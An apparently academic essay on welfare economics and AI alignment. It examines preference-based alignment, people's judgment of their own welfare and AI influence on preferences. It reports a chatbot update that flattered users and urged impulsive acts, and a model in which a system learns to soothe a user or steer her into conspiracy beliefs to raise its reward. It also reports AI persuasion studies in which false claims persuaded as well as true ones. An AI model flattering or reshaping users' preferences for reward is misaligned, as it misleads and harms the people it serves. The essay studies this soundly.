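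2. Rational agents maximize expected utility. They weight the score of each possible outcome by its probability and take the action with the highest total. Designers should hold AI systems to this standard.
3. An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as fully as possible.
4. It is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences as fully as possible.

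Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the first claim partly because people make systematic errors, and partly because a score leaves out too much. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank these options without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding £10 to either option would make her prefer it, and it wouldn't. A single score can't represent this, because it must rank one option higher or make them equal. It also doesn't record *why* she prefers something, which a system would need to predict what she would think of an option she has never seen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would model decisions in three stages: a person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs these values against each other as far as she can,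 and then decides.

Defenders of expected utility reply that anyone with such gaps in her preferences can be exploited. Suppose Maya cannot rank a hybrid against an estate car, but would rather have the hybrid than the same hybrid with a scratched door. She swaps her hybrid for the estate car, then swaps the estate car for the scratched hybrid. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with a car she likes less than the one she started with.

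Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on work by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, who point out that Maya can avoid this by refusing anything she likes less than an option she has already given up. Under this rule, whether she should accept the scratched hybrid depends on what she used to own, but some decision theorists think that only the options still open to her should matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that even if expected utility theory were right about how to pursue preferences, it would not explain which preferences are worth having.

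They object to the third claim because preferences change and vary with the situation. Sometimes a person's preferences change because she has learned more, and a system can then aim at what she would want if she knew more. But she may also take up a new way of life, or slowly adapt to an oppressive one, and her later preferences then need not be better informed than her earlier ones. Reflective equilibrium has the same difficulty, since careful thought may lead Maya to different conclusions at thirty and at fifty.

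Against the fourth claim, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's combined answers may not measure what matters. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but this doesn't show the chatbot would be fair to the stories' authors. If most of the people who rate a chatbot's answers fail to notice insults to a minority, developers who train it on those ratings will teach it to repeat the insults. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that any company able to build a system that served all of humanity impartially would have an incentive to do so.

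Instead, they want AI systems to follow norms that suit their roles and are agreed by the people affected. A good assistant would ask Maya what she needs instead of assuming. If the hybrid and the estate car are hard to compare, it would explain the differences without claiming that one is best. It would not manipulate her into wanting something else, and it would refuse to help her hide a fault from whoever buys her old car. A system with a different role would follow different norms, so one that checks whether cars are roadworthy should ignore how much Maya wants hers to pass.

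The proposal that AI should follow agreed norms is a more accurate description of current chatbot training than talk of preferences. Developers usually ask raters how well an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness. A rater comparing two answers about car loans need not want a car, so her ratings show what she thinks a good answer is, not what she wants for herself. On this view, developers already train systems to follow norms and should ask more openly whose norms they are.

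Getting people to agree may be difficult. Dealers might want the assistant to promote cars with a high profit margin. Even people with nothing to gain might disagree about whether it should mention fuel costs to a customer who asked only about the price, because some would find this helpful and others annoying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that in some cases the people most at risk should have more influence, or even a veto, as authors might have over the copying of their work. But someone still has to decide who is at risk and how much influence to give them.

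The problems with preferences can return when people are asked to agree on norms, because they may be ignorant of the facts, change their minds or give answers that depend on the wording. The problems also return when the assistant serves Maya, because it must still learn what each user prefers, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept. Still, the norms change what the assistant does with its conclusions. It can respect Maya's decision because the decision is hers, without assuming that she knows best, and it can leave hard choices to her without assuming that her preferences are complete.

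### Richer models of value

A dealer's AI assistant could follow good norms and still work for a firm that earns most of its money from expensive loans. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that companies, markets and governments need to serve what people value too. In their main example, a social network user wants meaningful connection. The recommender system measures this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. Each step loses more information about what the user cared about.

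Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on how institutions represent values. If Maya works late every night, a list of her preferences looks the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of her boss.

Some developers write down the values they want a system to follow. Edelman and colleagues give Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec as examples. In Constitutional AI, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, a language model criticizes and revises its own answers, and the developers then train it on the revisions. Edelman and colleagues object that written principles leave unclear what a value is, so a system has to work out for itself how to apply them. They argue that vague principles then fail in new situations and developers have to keep patching them. For instance, Edelman and colleagues fear that an AI moderator would ban members of a minority for using a slur the group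 has reclaimed.

A principle about users' immediate wants and longer-term interests would raise the same difficulty. If developers told Maya's assistant to give weight to both, it would still have to work out whether the convertible was a passing wish or something she would enjoy for years. The objection is stronger against a short list of principles than against a long document that explains the reasons for them and discusses difficult cases. Unlike a list of preferences, written guidance can include such reasons.

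Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record what a person values and why, and how her values support one another. Suppose Maya says she wants a car for the freedom it would give her. A conversation might reveal that she mainly wants to be able to reach her elderly mother quickly, and that she started looking at convertibles after seeing an advertisement. If her mother later moves in next door, a system that has this information can suggest that she may no longer need a car, whereas one that has only her ranking of cars above train tickets would keep offering her cars.

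Edelman and colleagues say that such models would not impose a particular vision of a good life. They compare the models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. But someone has to set those limits. They want to separate what "most people would recognize as legitimate values", such as love and responsibility, from tastes, fads and addictions. If Maya loves the convertible because it is beautiful, it is not obvious whether this is a value or a taste. And most people would hardly recognize counting grass, as Rawls's grass-counter does, as a legitimate value.

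They criticize economists who try to repair preferences for relying on outside judgments about which choices to exclude, but their own models require similar judgments. They can fairly reply that making such judgments openly is better, but openness makes their approach more honest than the economists' without making it more neutral. They also acknowledge that thick models are mostly theoretical and that few people have built one.

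Thick models allow that Maya's choices may not reveal what she wants and that her passing preferences may change, but they assume that she has lasting values, which she would still endorse on reflection and can explain when asked. If she has never considered whether she cares more about owning beautiful things or about saving money, the conversation may help to create the values that the system then records.

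## Whether people are good judges of their own welfare

A system that asks Maya what she values relies on her judgment of what makes her life go well. So does an economist who accepts Bernheim's first premise, that each of us is the best judge of our own well-being. Two kinds of evidence could count against this premise. Maya might mistake the means to her ends, as when she buys the convertible because she expects to enjoy driving it, then finds it cold and noisy. Or her ends might be bad for her, so that she gets exactly the life she wants and it is a poor one. Mistakes about means don't undermine her authority to choose her own ends, but bad ends would call even that into question. Neither kind of evidence shows that she isn't the best judge unless someone else would have judged better.

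Choosers have to predict what will benefit them, and Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, imagines several people who may be choosing badly. Jerry Lancaster would like to lose weight but misjudges the effect of his lunches, which he doesn't realise are high in calories. Pamela Harston knows that she can claim a tax credit and has thought for a long time that she will apply next month. Her delay counts mainly against the third premise, that preferences guide choices, because she judges correctly that she should apply. But she also misjudges what she will do next month. Studies of bad choices often mix such errors of judgment with failures to act on preferences.

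### Predicting one's own feelings

In a 1998 study, the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman asked large samples of students in the American Midwest and in Southern California how satisfied they were with their lives. Students in the two regions reported the same overall satisfaction. But other students, asked to rate the life of someone like themselves in one region or the other, expected the Californians to be more satisfied. Schkade and Kahneman's explanation was that people comparing the two places think about the weather, which matters much less to someone busy with exams and friends.

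Sunstein cites this study as evidence that people who move to California to be happier may be making a mistake. If so, their mistake is about the means to happiness. However, the students who made this error were predicting *other people's* satisfaction. Someone thinking of moving would probably make the same error about her own, but an official who advised her to go would probably make it too.

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have argued that people overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them. Linda Levine and colleagues disputed part of this in 2012. They suspected that a student who predicts her feelings after a bad grade is predicting how she will feel *about the grade*. Researchers later ask how she feels in general, when she may also be looking forward to a party, and count the difference as an error. When Levine and colleagues made both questions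 refer to the event, people predicted the intensity of their feelings accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied the following year that the bias also appears in studies without this ambiguity.

The disagreement matters less for choices than it might seem, because someone deciding whether to take a job needs to know how she will feel in general if she takes it. If she predicts only how she will feel when she thinks about the job, she may choose badly even if her prediction is accurate.

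The economist Steven Levitt invited people who could not decide whether to make a change in their lives, such as leaving a job or a partner, to let a coin toss settle it. They did not have to obey the coin, but those whose coin favoured the change were more likely to make it. On important decisions, they also reported being happier six months later than those whose coin favoured staying put. Since the coin was random, the two groups should have been alike beforehand. Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about big changes.

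His volunteers found their decisions hard enough to consult a coin, so we can infer little from the result about decisions people feel sure of. The result is also a test of their judgment only if they were trying to be happier. Sunstein imagines a professional tennis player, Mary, who does not find tennis much fun but wants to see how good she can get. Even if she retired because of a coin toss and became happier, she would not have been wrong to play.

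### Paying people to leave Facebook

Experiments on social media can compare the price people put on something with how they feel without it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The researchers first asked users how much they would want to be paid to do this, and the median answer was about $100.

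Those who left reported slightly higher well-being than those who stayed, by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of this size would move someone from scoring higher than 50% of people to scoring higher than just over 53%.

If users wanted only to feel better, demanding $100 to give up Facebook, which made them feel slightly worse, was a clear mistake about how to achieve that. But they may have wanted other things from it. People who left knew less about the news, and someone who values being informed might reasonably ask for compensation even if the news depresses her.

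The valuations are better evidence of a mistake, because people who spent the four weeks off Facebook valued it less afterwards. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues take this to suggest that the usual measures may overstate how much consumers gain from it. Perhaps users had discovered that they could manage without it, in which case their first valuations were misinformed. Or perhaps they had lost the habit, as a man who gives up sugar in his tea for a month may stop wanting it without having been wrong about how much he enjoyed it.

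*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments run before the 2020 presidential election. In each, one group deactivated an account for six weeks and the control group for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. An exploratory analysis suggested that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect.

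Northeastern Global News notes that people dropped out of the groups at different rates, which could distort the result. If those who felt worst without Instagram were also the most likely to stop answering surveys, the remaining responses would make leaving look better than it was.

Other trials have given inconsistent results. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) combined earlier experiments in which people gave up social media and, according to PsyPost, found no statistically significant change in pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings or life satisfaction. A user who predicted that a few weeks away would make little difference to her mood would therefore usually have been about right. Some people may have gained or lost a great deal, but these trials do not show that most users are badly mistaken about how social media makes them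 feel.

### Digital addiction

Many users think they spend too long on their phones. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with 1,933 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements (*Digital addiction*, 2026). An app on each participant's phone recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, more than half said they used their phones too much. About 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth, and about 42% wanted no change.

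Economists count a product as addictive if using it now makes people want it more later, and if people use it more than they had planned to. The experiment tested these two conditions separately:

- **Habit.** The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these people were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group.
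- **Self-control.** The researchers let some participants set daily limits on their own apps, which took effect from the next day. Nobody paid them to do it, but 89% used the limits, and their group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That implies that perfect self-control would reduce people's use from about two hours and 35 minutes a day to about an hour and 47 minutes. The effect varies widely, adding less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

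Most of this counts against the third premise. Someone who pays for a lock on her own phone has a clear view of what is good for her and expects to act against it. The 31% estimate depends on trusting that view, because it measures overuse by what people would choose in advance. Bernheim and Rangel would ask why what people plan in advance deserves more weight than the evening's scrolling. People's willingness to pay to enforce the plan is some reason to give it more weight here.

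The experiment provides some evidence against the first premise. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) also report that people are inattentive to how habits form and only partly aware of their self-control problems. A user may know that she scrolls too much on weekday evenings without seeing that tonight's hour will make tomorrow's more tempting. Her mistake is about means, because she misjudges what her present use will lead to.

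Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. With about 17 such periods in a year and about 254 million American users, the total is roughly $20 billion a year. They stress that this loss does not make social media harmful on balance. People can use something more than they would like and still be glad to have it. Other estimates imply that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users.

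The effects on well-being support the same conclusion. Paying people to cut down raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, largely because they could concentrate better. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could have been chance. Neither the payments nor the limits had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

The participants had volunteered, and the researchers guided them through setting limits that matched their own ideals, so a phone timer alone would probably achieve less. The experiment also took place before short videos became as popular as they are now. The estimated self-control problem grew when the researchers adjusted their sample to resemble the country as a whole.

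### Platforms that people use and wish away

The estimates of $50 billion and more assume that an app makes a user $55 better off if she would need $55 to give it up. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) shows how this assumption can fail even if she understands her situation perfectly. Her $55 may measure how unpleasant it would be to leave while everyone else stays, and she might still prefer that nobody had the app, herself included. The paper's term for such a product is "product market trap".

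They write *u*(1, *X*) for how well off a person is if she uses the app while a fraction *X* of others do, and *u*(0, *X*) if she does not use it. For a free app, there are then two measures of what a user gains:

- The usual measure is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*), which compares using the app with being left out.
- The other is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0), which compares using the app with a world in which nobody does.

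The two are equal only if other people's use doesn't affect someone who stays off the app. Earlier studies of social media had generally assumed that it doesn't.

To measure both, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They first asked how much money students would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while others carried on. They then asked how much students would need if the researchers had also offered money to all other participating students at the same university to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants to deactivate together. The answers could affect what students were paid and whether they had to leave the app, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

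| Average value to current users of keeping the app for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Compared with leaving when others have had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with all participants leaving together | −$24 | −$6 |

The minus signs mean that the average user would pay to have everyone leave. Taken at face value, the TikTok figures imply that being off the app while others use it is $79 worse for her than nobody having it (−24 − 55 = −79). She uses TikTok because that leaves her only $24 worse off.

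In the last comparison, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app, so the averages do not just reflect a few people with strong feelings. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) also reports that students who did not use the apps were even more eager to remove them. Only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without map apps, which people do not use to keep up with one another. This makes it less likely that the students simply disliked technology.

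Among users who wanted the app gone, 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. Deseret News (2026) quotes that year's World Happiness Report as concluding that many people would be better off with less social media, "and they are aware of that fact."

If that is right, these students are good judges of their own welfare. The researchers know about the trap only through the students' answers and their choices about money. But we can't infer from the students' use of the app that it benefits them. A student who prefers having the app to being left out chooses the best option available to her. She would most like everyone to leave, but she can't bring that about alone.

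A student might still be wrong about what would happen if she left a social media platform. Bursztyn and colleagues allow that fear of missing out could rest on a misperception. If she expects her friends to stop inviting her to things, but they would text her instead, she has made a mistake about means. The lower value people placed on Facebook after four weeks without it is consistent with this. Researchers could test it by asking students to predict how many invitations they would miss, then counting how many they did miss.

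Only 57% of the students who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. People happy with the apps may have been more likely to refuse, which could bias the figures. Participants also thought the joint Instagram deactivation had only about a 45% chance of happening. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates too mild, since students who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the app.

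Although 60% of TikTok users would pay to have everyone leave the app for four weeks, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Among Instagram users, 57% said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Perhaps some TikTok users wanted a break from the app more than they wanted it gone. Whatever the reason, the share of users who seem trapped on an app depends on which question they are asked.

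### AI systems that flatter

Flattery is a harder test of the first premise than TikTok, because the students knew what they disliked about TikTok, while people who enjoy a flattering answer may not notice anything wrong with it.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users too readily. That May, the company reported that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

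OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the new signal, along with other changes, had probably weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

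The company was explaining its own failure, and it gave no figures that would let outsiders check how much the buttons contributed. Controlled experiments give firmer evidence that people like flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two in 2025, with 1,604 participants in all. In one, people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or did not. Those who got the flattering chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

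Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar for politics in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them, and short conversations with the agreeable ones made them more extreme and more certain in their views. They also tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased.

Suppose Norman has missed his sister's wedding and asks a chatbot whether he should apologise. It tells him he was right to put himself first, and he gives the answer a thumbs-up. If he wants to be on good terms with her, he has misjudged what the answer will do for him, and he will find out when she stops returning his calls, after the company has recorded his rating. If he only wants comfort after a bad day, his rating may be accurate.

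Neither study followed people long enough to show that flattery made their lives worse. Someone who has quarrelled with a bullying relative may be better off not making up, and a person who becomes more certain of a political view may be right about it. The experiments do show that people give a chatbot higher ratings when it agrees with them, whether or not its advice is good, so a thumbs-up is poor evidence of an answer's longer-term effects. They don't show that Norman would still want flattery if he saw both answers and knew that one of the chatbots was built to agree with him.

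### Local errors or general ones

Sunstein writes that the case for trusting choosers has "taken a real battering from behavioral findings", but he keeps a presumption in its favour. He argues that almost all the errors behavioural economists study are about the means to people's ends. Correcting them is like giving a driver satellite navigation, which helps her reach a destination she has chosen.

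Most of the evidence here fits that description. The people who overuse their phones want to use them less, and Norman wants to keep his sister. The errors also occur where a defender of the premise would expect them, when consequences arrive slowly or when other people's behaviour limits what anyone can choose alone. Sunstein cites research showing that people make some food choices that are bad given what else they care about. A person knows at once how her lunch tastes, but its effects on her health take years to appear.

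Outsiders can also misjudge what is good for people. OpenAI had test results and expert testers, and still thought the flattering model was ready for release. Researchers who have run trials for years disagree about whether leaving social media improves people's mood. An economist can also mistake a taste for a bias, for example by assuming that car buyers overlook fuel costs when they know the costs but care more about speed.

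This reply has a limit, because outsiders can be better judges of one thing without being better judges in general. A nutritionist may know nothing about what Lancaster wants from life and still estimate the calories in his lunch far better than he can. Even if Lancaster is mistaken only about means, the mistake can still harm him, for example by giving him diabetes.

To find out whether errors are local or general, researchers would need to follow the same people through many kinds of decision, from lunches and phones to pensions and marriages. They would ask people beforehand what they wanted and expected from each choice, then check what happened. Local errors should be concentrated in a few areas and shrink as people gain experience and information. General errors should appear even in choices people have made hundreds of times, and persist after someone has explained the consequences.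 The experiments on social media and flattery each cover only one kind of choice. Rathje, Asimovic and colleagues, in *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, plan a trial in 23 countries, which should show how much the effects of cutting down vary. It would also test people's judgment if participants first predicted those effects.

Researchers would also need predictions from an outsider, such as a doctor or a statistical model, for the same decisions. As with Elena and her brother, only the cases where the outsider and the chooser disagree matter. If the outsider did better than choosers on pensions but worse on marriages, people would have a reason to take advice about pensions.

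No such study could show by itself that people's ends are bad for them. A heavy drinker may have tried a year sober, predict every consequence of drinking correctly and still prefer to drink. Anyone who calls him, or the smoker who knows the risks, a bad judge of his own good needs a theory of welfare as well as data.

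## Whether preferences are coherent and stable, including when an AI system influences them

Bernheim's second premise is that coherent and stable preferences govern our judgments. This excludes cases like a heavy drinker who wants to stop each morning and wants a drink each night, even though he correctly predicts every consequence of drinking. His choices do not show which life is better for him, even if he is an excellent judge of his own good.

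### Choosing, pricing and framing

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. People chose one bet from each pair and separately put a price on every bet. Of the 173 people in the first experiment, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

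Someone who prefers the safer of two bets but puts a higher price on the riskier one can lose money. If she prices the riskier bet at $5 and the safer one at $4, she might buy the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer one, and sell that for $4. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that such reversals came from careless answers to questions with little at stake, but when they repeated the experiment with real money in 1979, the reversals remained.

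The wording of a choice can matter as much as the method of asking. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and 72% chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another group read the same outcome described as 400 people dying, and 22% chose it. Some readers may have taken "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions would differ in meaning. The question also concerns strangers' lives, so it is only indirect evidence about how people judge their own welfare.

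Adding an option can also change a choice. Woodford (2017), in *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science*, describes "decoy effects", in which shoppers become more willing to buy one of two products when a third appears beside them. Suppose a shop sells a basic phone for £200 and one with a better camera for £300. If it adds a £320 phone with a slightly worse camera than the £300 one, hardly anyone will buy it, but more people may buy the £300 phone. Ben did something similar when he switched from the salad to the sandwich because soup was on the menu.

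### Whether choices fit any single ranking

Psychologists designed these experiments to find inconsistency. *Who Is (More) Rational?*, a 2014 paper by the economists Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman, tested how consistent people are in choices that weren't designed to expose inconsistency. The participants were 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. Each made 25 decisions about dividing a budget between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, with an equal chance for each. The prices of the accounts changed from one decision to the next, so the researchers could check whether any single ranking of the options fitted all 25 choices.

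They scored each person by how much her budgets would have to shrink to remove the contradictions. Suppose a shopper buys basket A in a week when basket B would have cost 90% of what she spent. The next week she buys B, when A would have cost 80% of what she spent. Each purchase suggests that she prefers the basket she bought. If she had had slightly less than 90% of her money each week, she could not have afforded B in the first week, and the contradiction would disappear. Her score is therefore 0.90. A score of 1 means that there were no contradictions.

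The average score was about 0.88. People with more education and higher incomes tended to score higher, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth. Most people's choices were therefore far from random, but a 12% cut in the budget is not negligible. As with Ann's lunches, consistency doesn't show that someone chose well. A person who put all her money into the first account every time would score a perfect 1, even in rounds where the second account was cheaper and just as likely to pay.

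The experiment tested one kind of decision in one format over a short period. Someone could score 1 and still reverse her preference when asked for a price, or want something else next year. *PRISM-X* (2026) covers a longer period and is more favourable to the second premise. It reports that 530 people reread instructions they had written about 22 months earlier for how an AI model should behave, and 488 of them (92%) agreed that the instructions still represented their preferences. Seeing their old instructions may have encouraged them to agree, and it is easier to keep endorsing a general principle than to rank two similar answers the same way twice.

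### Error, several selves or construction

Bernheim distinguishes three explanations for inconsistent choices. The first is that people have stable preferences but something distorts their choices. Random slips alone cannot explain the reversals between bets, because people who chose the riskier bet seldom put a higher price on the safer one. A systematic distortion might explain them. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people naming a price in dollars start from the $16 prize and adjust too little for the chance of losing.

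An economist who accepts this explanation can look for a setting without the distortion. Woodford describes an experiment by Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky in which American consumers chose between ordinary and efficient light bulbs at various prices. Consumers whose attention the researchers had drawn to energy costs were considerably more willing to buy efficient bulbs. Allcott and Taubinsky treated the informed choices as people's true preferences, and calculated that a modest subsidy for efficient bulbs would make people better off but a ban on ordinary ones would make them worse off. This approach is persuasive when one group knows more than the other, but it is harder to say whether choosing a bet or pricing it is the undistorted way to value it.

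On the second explanation, a person has several sets of preferences that coexist or alternate. Bernheim compares this to "a mild form of multiple personality disorder", but some versions sound less strange. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes four layers of preference: momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that form part of a person's identity, and general values. A father who works late to support his family, and so never sees them, is pursuing a practical goal that conflicts with the commitment it was meant to serve.

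The third explanation, Bernheim's own, is that people construct a preference when they need one to make a choice. He therefore calls the second premise "untenable". If someone makes the same choice every week, Bernheim infers only that she weighs things up in a similar way each time, not that she consults a ranking in her head. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. One would expect this if choosing helps to form a preference.

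Different explanations may be right about different choices. A diner who has eaten at the same café for years may have a settled preference for soup, but make up a price on the spot for a bet she has never seen before. The second premise would hold for her choice of soup but not for the price she puts on the bet. If the preferences she constructs conflict, an economist may be able to rank only the options she chooses between consistently.

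### Ten pounds now or fifteen tomorrow

The discounting that Evans and colleagues modelled can make people change their minds as a reward gets closer, and a simpler rule has the same effect. Suppose a woman gives money she will receive tomorrow or later half the weight of money she receives today. She faces two offers:

- £10 now or £15 tomorrow. She compares 10 with 15 × 0.5 = 7.5, and takes the £10.
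- £10 in 30 days or £15 in 31 days. She compares 10 × 0.5 = 5 with 15 × 0.5 = 7.5, and chooses to wait for the £15.

After 30 days, the second offer is now identical to the first, and she changes her mind, although she still weighs money by the same rule.

Suppose someone plans to wait for £15 but takes £10 when she can have it immediately. We can trust her plan, because she made it free of temptation, or her later choice, because only then could she feel what £10 in the hand was worth. If the plan shows what is better for her, she loses £5 by taking the £10. The same question arises when someone resolves in the morning to skip cake and later eats it.

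The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson have a theory on which both choices are distorted. As Woodford explains it, people judge future rewards by imagining them, and they imagine distant ones less clearly. Someone with only a vague picture of a reward sensibly gives it less weight, so she acts as if she were impatient even if she cares about next month as much as today. On this theory she has no reason to bind herself to a plan, because she will see the options more clearly on the day. But she also saves less than her true preferences require, and Woodford thinks this could justify the government in saving on her behalf.

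We can't tell from the two choices alone whether temptation or poor foresight explains her reversal. It would help to know whether she would pay to be held to her plan. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, many people paid for limits on their own use, which suggests they saw their later choices as lapses. Someone who refuses such limits may expect to judge better when the time comes, or may not have noticed that she keeps changing her mind.

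### When satisfying preferences rewards changing them

An AI system that a person uses every day can also change what she wants. If developers train it to satisfy her preferences, it can score well by giving her what she wants, or by leading her to want what it can easily provide. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe an assistant that Alice has asked to help her eat healthily. Soothing her worries about her health would satisfy her more than nagging her would, so a system trained to maximize her future satisfaction learns to soothe her, and she ends up eating badly but perfectly content.

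In the usual mathematical model, a system's actions change the world but the reward function stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, let the reward function change too. They write θ (theta) for a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and *R*_θ for the reward function that goes with it. Because the system's actions can change θ, developers must decide which θ to use when scoring those actions.

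In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob doesn't want to see them, and would give each showing a score of −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each showing +100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his original state. Suppose it runs for ten days, and that leaving him alone always scores 0:

| Whose preferences count | Score for showing conspiracy theories every day | What the system should do | Main drawback |
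|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial ones | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | Leave him alone | If Bob had started as a believer, the system would keep him one |
| Bob's current ones, each day | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | Show them every day | A bad first day is worth it for the nine days after |
| Bob's final ones | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | Show them every day | Bob's earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those Bob would have on reflection | Depends on what he would conclude | Depends on the same thing | Someone must decide what counts as proper reflection |

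Bob's initial preferences, which many people will favour when they look at the table, can also lead to misery. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet and who will hate the life if he gets it. A system that follows his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him while he suffers. Following people's initial preferences also prevents them from benefiting when their preferences change for good reasons. A therapy chatbot trained on a man's opinions when he first uses it may reinforce unhealthy habits of thought that he endorses at that time.

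Carroll and colleagues think common training methods already use some of these standards, though no one chose them. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over a long period come close to using current preferences, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. Chatbot training is closer to using final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery has already influenced them.

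Planning over a shorter period sometimes helps. Over two days, converting Bob earns −100 + 100 = 0, no more than leaving him alone, and it becomes worthwhile only over three days or more. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead would choose it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning periods.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious standard, under which the system may act only if the results score at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's original self objects to the conspiracy theories, so the system must leave him alone. That seems right here, but in many cases the rule would forbid the system from acting at all.

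The numbers also don't measure whether an influence is good. Suppose Bob hates running, and an app nags him into it until he loves it. If we score his first run −100 and every later run +100, the mathematics is the same as before. Most people would be much less troubled by the running app, because running is healthy and conspiracy theories are false, but the scores don't include those judgments about health and truth.

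### How much AI systems change what people want

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat unrelated to politics, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more.

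In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. People were poor at noticing falsehoods, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Many participants may therefore have changed their opinion of a policy because their beliefs about it changed, without any change in what they ultimately cared about.

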